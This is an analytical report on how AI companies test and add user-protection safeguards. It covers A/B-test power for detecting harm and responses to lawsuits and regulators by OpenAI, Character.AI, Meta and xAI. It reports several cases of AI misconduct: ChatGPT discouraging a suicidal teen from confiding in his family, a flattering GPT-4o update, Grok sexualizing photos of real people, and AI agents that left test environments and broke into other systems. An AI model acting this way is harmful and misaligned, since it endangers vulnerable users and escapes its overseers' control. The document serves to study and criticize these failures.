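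The best measurements of reminders and time limits come from phones and social media. *Time2Stop* (2024) tested prompts meant to interrupt excessive phone use. People had spent an average of 214 minutes on the monitored apps in the week before the prompts began. The most effective version reduced this by about 10% (22 minutes), but the control version reduced it by nearly 7% (14 minutes), so better timing may explain only the remaining 7 or 8 minutes.

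Only some of these effects last. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), people who saw reminders of their goals on Facebook visited the site less often, even after the reminders ended. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-video apps, found that 13.7% of consecutive sessions resumed within five minutes, so a reminder can end a session without saving much time.

Evidence about chatbots is thinner. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in 2025, but its description of them in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave no figure for their effect on use. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude for about a week. Every participant had the week without warnings first, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from other changes between the two weeks.

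Lower use isn't always bad for users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Some were randomly assigned to do so, and the paper found that abstaining reduced loneliness. Giving up AI is a far stronger measure than a break reminder, and people who accept such an offer may differ from other users. Still, an engagement metric would have counted everyone who stopped as a failure.

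### What an A/B test can detect

Suppose the product team for the morning check-in wants to know whether removing the two-message limit brings more people back each day. Before the A/B test, an analyst works out how many users each group needs. A common formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p₁ is the rate with the limit and p₂ is the rate without it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of finding a difference when the limit makes none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

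To detect a rise in daily return from 50% to 50.5%, the team needs:

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.249975) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000 users per group

The same formula works for harms. The table starts from OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

| Change to detect | From | To | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point more daily return | 50% | 50.5% | 157,000 |
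| Harm doubles | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Harm rises by a tenth | 0.07% | 0.077% | 2.4 million |

A test large enough to measure the half-point gain could easily detect a doubling of the harm. In groups of 157,000 users each, about 110 people would show these signs with the limit and 220 without it. The company would miss the difference only if nobody counted these cases. OpenAI, for example, had good A/B results for its flattering GPT-4o update but no test for sycophancy.

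The same test would probably miss a 10% rise even if someone counted the affected people. The groups would have about 110 and 121 affected people, and chance alone often produces a gap of 11. The difference would be statistically significant only about one time in nine. Yet OpenAI's 0.07% is about 560,000 people, so a 10% rise would add another 56,000.

Real tests are less sensitive than these figures suggest, because software that looks for signs of distress makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is accurate. If half of the 0.07% were false alarms, a doubling of the real cases would raise the measured rate only to 0.105%, and detecting that increase would take about 112,000 users per group instead of 34,000. A two-week test would also miss dependence that takes months to develop.

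In a meeting about the two-message limit, an analyst might report that removing it raises daily return by half a point, a statistically significant result. The safety reviewer would say that removing it might harm some people, but that the test found no significant difference in harm. Executives can easily mistake this for evidence that there is no difference. Because only the gain has been quantified, they would remove the limit, even if everyone in the room would accept half a point less use to prevent 56,000 cases of serious distress.

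### Limits on harm set before the test

A company can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an increase in harm a test must rule out. For example, it could keep the message limit unless the test rules out a 25% rise in signs of serious distress. If the 157,000-person groups then had 110 affected people each, a team would ordinarily conclude that there was "no significant difference" and remove the limit. Under this rule it couldn't, because equal counts in groups of that size are still compatible with a rise of slightly more than 25%. The product team would have to run a larger test or keep the limit.

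If removing the limit causes no extra harm, groups of about 360,000 people would give the team an 80% chance of passing. One harmless change in five would still fail and need more testing. Larger tests expose more people to a version that may hurt them, so the company should start small and stop early if the counts differ sharply between groups.

ChatGPT has enough users for such tests, since two groups of 2.4 million would together be less than 1% of its weekly users in late 2025. A startup with 100,000 users can't run tests that large, but it can test the model on difficult conversations written for the purpose. OpenAI used more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health and scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 92% compliance with its rules, up from 27% for the previous version. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 92% to 87% would take about 590 conversations for each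 version. These tests don't measure how many users will be harmed, but they can show before launch that the model has become worse at handling people in distress.

OpenAI said it would add tests of emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard checks on future models, but it didn't announce a passing score. AI companies have rarely, if ever, published a limit on harm among their users that product changes must stay within.

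Companies do limit how much they will give up for safeguards. Meta capped lost revenue at 0.15%, according to the manager who passed on the figure. Sharma and colleagues did something similar for a better reason. They first capped the increase in false alarms at half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations, then chose the settings that stopped the most attacks. They published the caps and the resulting protection, so readers can judge the trade-off.

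A limit on harm would need the same openness, and someone other than the product team should choose it. The safety staff would also have to agree beforehand on how to count harm, because OpenAI's clinical experts agreed only 71–77% of the time when judging the model's responses. If the company sets the limit after seeing the results, the product team can argue for one that its feature already meets.

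## What changed after lawsuits, regulators and public pressure

Courts and regulators can make a company pay for harm that its own tests never measured. The day counts below run from the first major lawsuit, news report or regulator's demand to the date the company announced or released a safeguard. They show how quickly the safeguard followed the pressure, but they can't prove that the pressure caused it, because the company may have begun the work earlier.

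### ChatGPT after the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in the weeks before Adam died, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from sharing his intentions with his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

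On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a blog post promising improvements, according to Belanger's *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage* (2025). A week later, it announced parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. It released the controls 34 days after the lawsuit, on September 29. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, reduce sensitive content and decide whether ChatGPT remembered past chats, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen’s Suicide* (2025). They could also receive an alert if their child seemed at acute risk of self-harm.

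The update that improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress followed 38 days after the lawsuit, on October 3. Age prediction estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18. OpenAI had planned it for December but released it 147 days after the lawsuit, on January 20, 2026. It may protect more teenagers than the parental controls do, because it can apply restrictions even if no parent has linked an account. The child-protection group CHILD USA criticized the parental controls for being opt-in and relying on imperfect detection.

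OpenAI staff had warned about the underlying danger years earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." They don't report that anyone proposed parental controls at the time. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, which the law required them to look for, but they didn't search for signs of self-harm until later.

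Tests of the new safeguards gave mixed results. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o. But it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

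On August 18, 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter default version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. It limits content about self-harm and eating disorders and does not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media reported that promised guardrails weren't working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Common Sense Media also campaigns on this subject, and its chief executive had already said that AI companions aren't safe for children (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*). Its tests should therefore be repeated, but not dismissed.

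Elgan argued that the teen version proves OpenAI can make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. Some adults want fewer restrictions, and responded to the 2025 changes with demands to "treat us like adults". Each side has a point about some safeguards. Adults may have good reasons to discuss violence or sex, but they would lose little if the chatbot stopped implying that it had feelings for them.

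### The erotic chat feature

In 2021, after an internal argument over the companion app Replika, OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. On October 14, 2025, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit was filed, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI told The New York Times that it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it announced the feature before getting their answer.

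The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had objected unanimously when they met in January. One warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The newspaper also reported that the age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Minors misclassified this way could get access to the feature.

By then, according to the Journal, OpenAI had dismissed one of the feature's internal opponents. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, lost her job in January after telling colleagues that she opposed erotic chat and doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Outsiders have no access to the internal investigation and can't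 tell who is right.

The feature still hasn't been released. OpenAI missed the December date, then a new target in the first quarter of 2026, and eventually left the project without a launch date. In September, ChatGPT still applied its ordinary restrictions to requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The people who objected got the result they wanted, at least for now, but it isn't clear how much their arguments contributed, because the problems with age checks gave OpenAI a separate reason to wait.

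### Character.AI's ban for minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become emotionally dependent on one before he killed himself. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed teenagers' mental health and exposed them to sexual material.

Character.AI first made smaller changes, such as a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, a year and a week after Garcia's lawsuit, it announced that it would end back-and-forth conversations for users under 18. ABC 17 News reported that the company acknowledged questions about how teenagers do and should use such chatbots. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots 16 days earlier, so legislators may have influenced the ban as much as the families did.

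In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to Dawn. The settlements spared the families a trial, but a trial might have revealed whether staff had proposed a ban before Setzer died.

A ban removes more risk than a filter, because a filter has to work in every conversation. But a ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Gioino (2026) noted in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that some children have drawn facial hair on themselves to fool age-estimation software.

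### Meta's chatbots

Meta staff had asked for a way to let parents turn off the company's AI characters, but the New Mexico emails show that leaders had refused by March 2024. Reuters published Meta's permissive chatbot rules on August 14, 2025. Meta soon promised to stop its bots from having simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. On October 17, 64 days after the Reuters story and about 19 months after the refusal, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*).

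Meta planned to release the controls in four countries early in 2026. Instead, it announced on January 23 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). The suspension went further than the switch that staff had asked for. A spokesperson said Meta was rebuilding the characters and didn't want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. That is a sensible engineering reason, but Meta could have left the old characters available while it rebuilt them. New Mexico's case against the company was also about to go to trial.

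In October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This protects some of a teenager's privacy, but a parent who sees "health" on a list won't know whether the subject was a sports injury or self-harm.

### The states' settlement with Meta

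Meta's largest settlement concerns Facebook and Instagram. A coalition of states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta designed its platforms to make children use them compulsively and misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta signed a settlement a week later. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), said the settlement still needed court approval, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge approved it within hours of the filing. The deadlines began to run on August 27, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

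Some terms become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties.

| Term | Meta alone | If its rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18, unless a parent lifts it | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | Up to about $17 billion |

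Meta must also mute notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes from minors, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years. Meta has to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the results.

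The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue at its 2025 rate. The time limits may cost the company more, because they directly reduce use. Under the clause about rivals, Meta's limits become stricter if its competitors accept the same limits. This weakens a common objection to such safeguards, that users will move to a less careful competitor. By contrast, the rival clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards when competitors have weaker ones.

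The settlement does not ban romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, although New Mexico had already won such a ban in court. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino he had hoped a national settlement would match it. New Mexico also won $375 million from a jury in March and $567 million from a judge in August. In April, Meta had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the state's demands.

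### Grok's sexualized images

Around New Year 2026, people on X used Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The British regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation on January 5. On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, nine days after Ofcom's first demand, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

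CNN reported that xAI's safety team was small and had lost several members in the preceding weeks. CNN's sources said Elon Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tool. These reports suggest that safety staff had little influence, but they don't establish that anyone had proposed this restriction and been overruled. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

The restriction did not work reliably at first. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the announcement, it still often made sexualized pictures of real people, even when the journalists said the person had not consented. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

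| Safeguard | Pressure | Days to response | Had staff proposed it? | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: parental controls | Raine lawsuit | 34 | Not known, but staff had warned of the danger | Teen protections failed in five areas in 2026 |
| ChatGPT: better responses to distress | Raine lawsuit | 38 | Work had begun before the lawsuit | Better than GPT-4o, but weak in long conversations |
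| ChatGPT: age prediction | Raine lawsuit | 147 | Not known | Reportedly misjudged 12% of minors at one point |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | Garcia lawsuit | 372 | Not known | None known |
| Meta: parents can turn off AI characters | Reuters report | 64, to announcement | Yes, by March 2024 | None known |
| Meta: no AI characters for teenagers | Reuters report | 162, to announcement | Not known | None known |
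| Facebook and Instagram: time limits | States' lawsuit | 1,037, to settlement | Not known | None yet; an auditor is to check compliance for five years |
| Grok: no sexualized edits of real people | Ofcom's demand | 9 | Not known | Often failed in early tests |

The quickest response came when governments could block the product, and the slowest came when a company could keep negotiating. Meta and the states had negotiated for more than two years, according to PPC Land, but reached terms only after a jury had begun hearing evidence. A few cases can't establish a general rule, though, and some safeguards take much longer to build than others.

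### Would the companies have acted anyway?

OpenAI announced its plans a week after the Raine lawsuit and wrote that "this work has already been underway", according to *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit*. Good evidence supports this claim. The head of safety systems had presented his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June, and OpenAI had released the less flattering GPT-5 on August 7, before the lawsuit. The company probably would have improved ChatGPT's responses to distress without being sued.

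But the lawsuit may have changed the order of the work and its deadline. OpenAI publicly committed to a 120-day plan, and a public deadline makes it easier for a team to get engineers. The company's internal schedule from before August 26 would show whether parental controls were moved up, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

The same defense is much weaker for Meta's parental switch. Staff had already asked for it and leaders had refused, so the time needed to build it can't explain the whole delay. No known change in the technology during those 19 months explains the reversal, but in that time the public learned of Meta's chatbot rules and several governments began asking questions. Outside pressure is the most likely explanation, though Meta might have changed its mind for another reason.

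Pressure can also fade. Altman announced erotic chat within two months of the Raine lawsuit, while OpenAI was still building the age checks the feature would need. A court order is more durable because it still binds the company after press coverage ends.

### Pressure favors safeguards that people can see

A company facing lawsuits or public pressure needs a change it can announce, such as a time limit, which parents can understand and journalists can verify. A chatbot's judgment late in a long conversation was closer to what failed in Adam Raine's case, but improvements to it are harder to announce.

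Instagram's "Take a Break" feature shows that a visible safeguard may do little. It nudged teenagers to close the app, but the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting it publicly although very few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public. The new settlement again includes prompts to pause, but the advocacy group Fairplay doubted they would work and objected that the settlement relied too much on parents. The two-hour limit is stronger because it applies by default and a teenager can't dismiss it.

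Visible safeguards also have drawbacks. Meta has to estimate every user's age to apply different rules to minors, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that this would subject all users to invasive checks. That objection is strongest when a service asks for identity documents and weaker when every user gets the same setting by default, because the company then doesn't need to know anyone's age.

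Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted "effectiveness obligations" instead. An independent auditor would measure how much harm young people experience, and the company would have to reduce it. The company would gain nothing from adding a button that nobody used, but it would have an incentive to dispute how the auditor counted harm, so the court would need to settle the method first.

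### What the law requires companies to publish

New laws on the most capable models mostly require companies to publish and report. They cover few of the harms described above.

| Law | In force | Publish or report | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents within 15 days | Follow the published framework; don't retaliate against whistleblowers |
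| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | Follow the published framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Safety framework; independent audits every year from 2028 | Depends mainly on what the company has promised |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Technical documents, serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model |

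Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published safety framework. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid a penalty for breaking a promise to pause by removing the promise from its framework first.

SB 53 mostly requires a document about safeguards, and it concentrates on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to hide suicidal thoughts falls outside that definition. SB 243, California's separate law on companion chatbots, addresses this kind of harm more directly by requiring safeguards in the product. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and remind known minors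 to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

New York also caps fines at $1 million for a first violation, and raises the cap to $3 million for repeat violations. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised, which no one could learn from reading the company's framework.

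European penalties are much larger. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would be harder than a fine to treat as an ordinary business expense.

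The first big test of these powers may involve models that customers never used. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act does not cover some of the most dangerous work a company does before releasing a product.

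### Protection for employees who report risks

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report. EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

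These rules would give employees like the two who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring a better chance of keeping their jobs, if their concern met the legal definition, but wouldn't require the executives to turn the monitors on. SB 53 doesn't give employees a general right to share confidential information with journalists or outside researchers, so a company can still dismiss employees who do.

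### Customers, app stores and insurers

Companies that buy AI products can also demand safeguards, but there is little evidence that they do. The interview studies found that business customers had helped staff win support for work on explaining AI decisions. But these customers have narrower interests than the public. A bank buying a chatbot, for example, will worry about its own data and customers before it worries about teenagers using another version.

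Apple and Google could act faster than a court because they control how most people install phone apps. In January 2026, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores over the sexualized images, but both apps stayed available. Removing a popular app annoys a store's customers, so the store has reason to hesitate even when the app breaks its rules.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. An exclusion lets a safety lead warn her executives that the company would have to pay for any harm itself, but it doesn't give her a figure to show them, as a discount for tested safeguards would.
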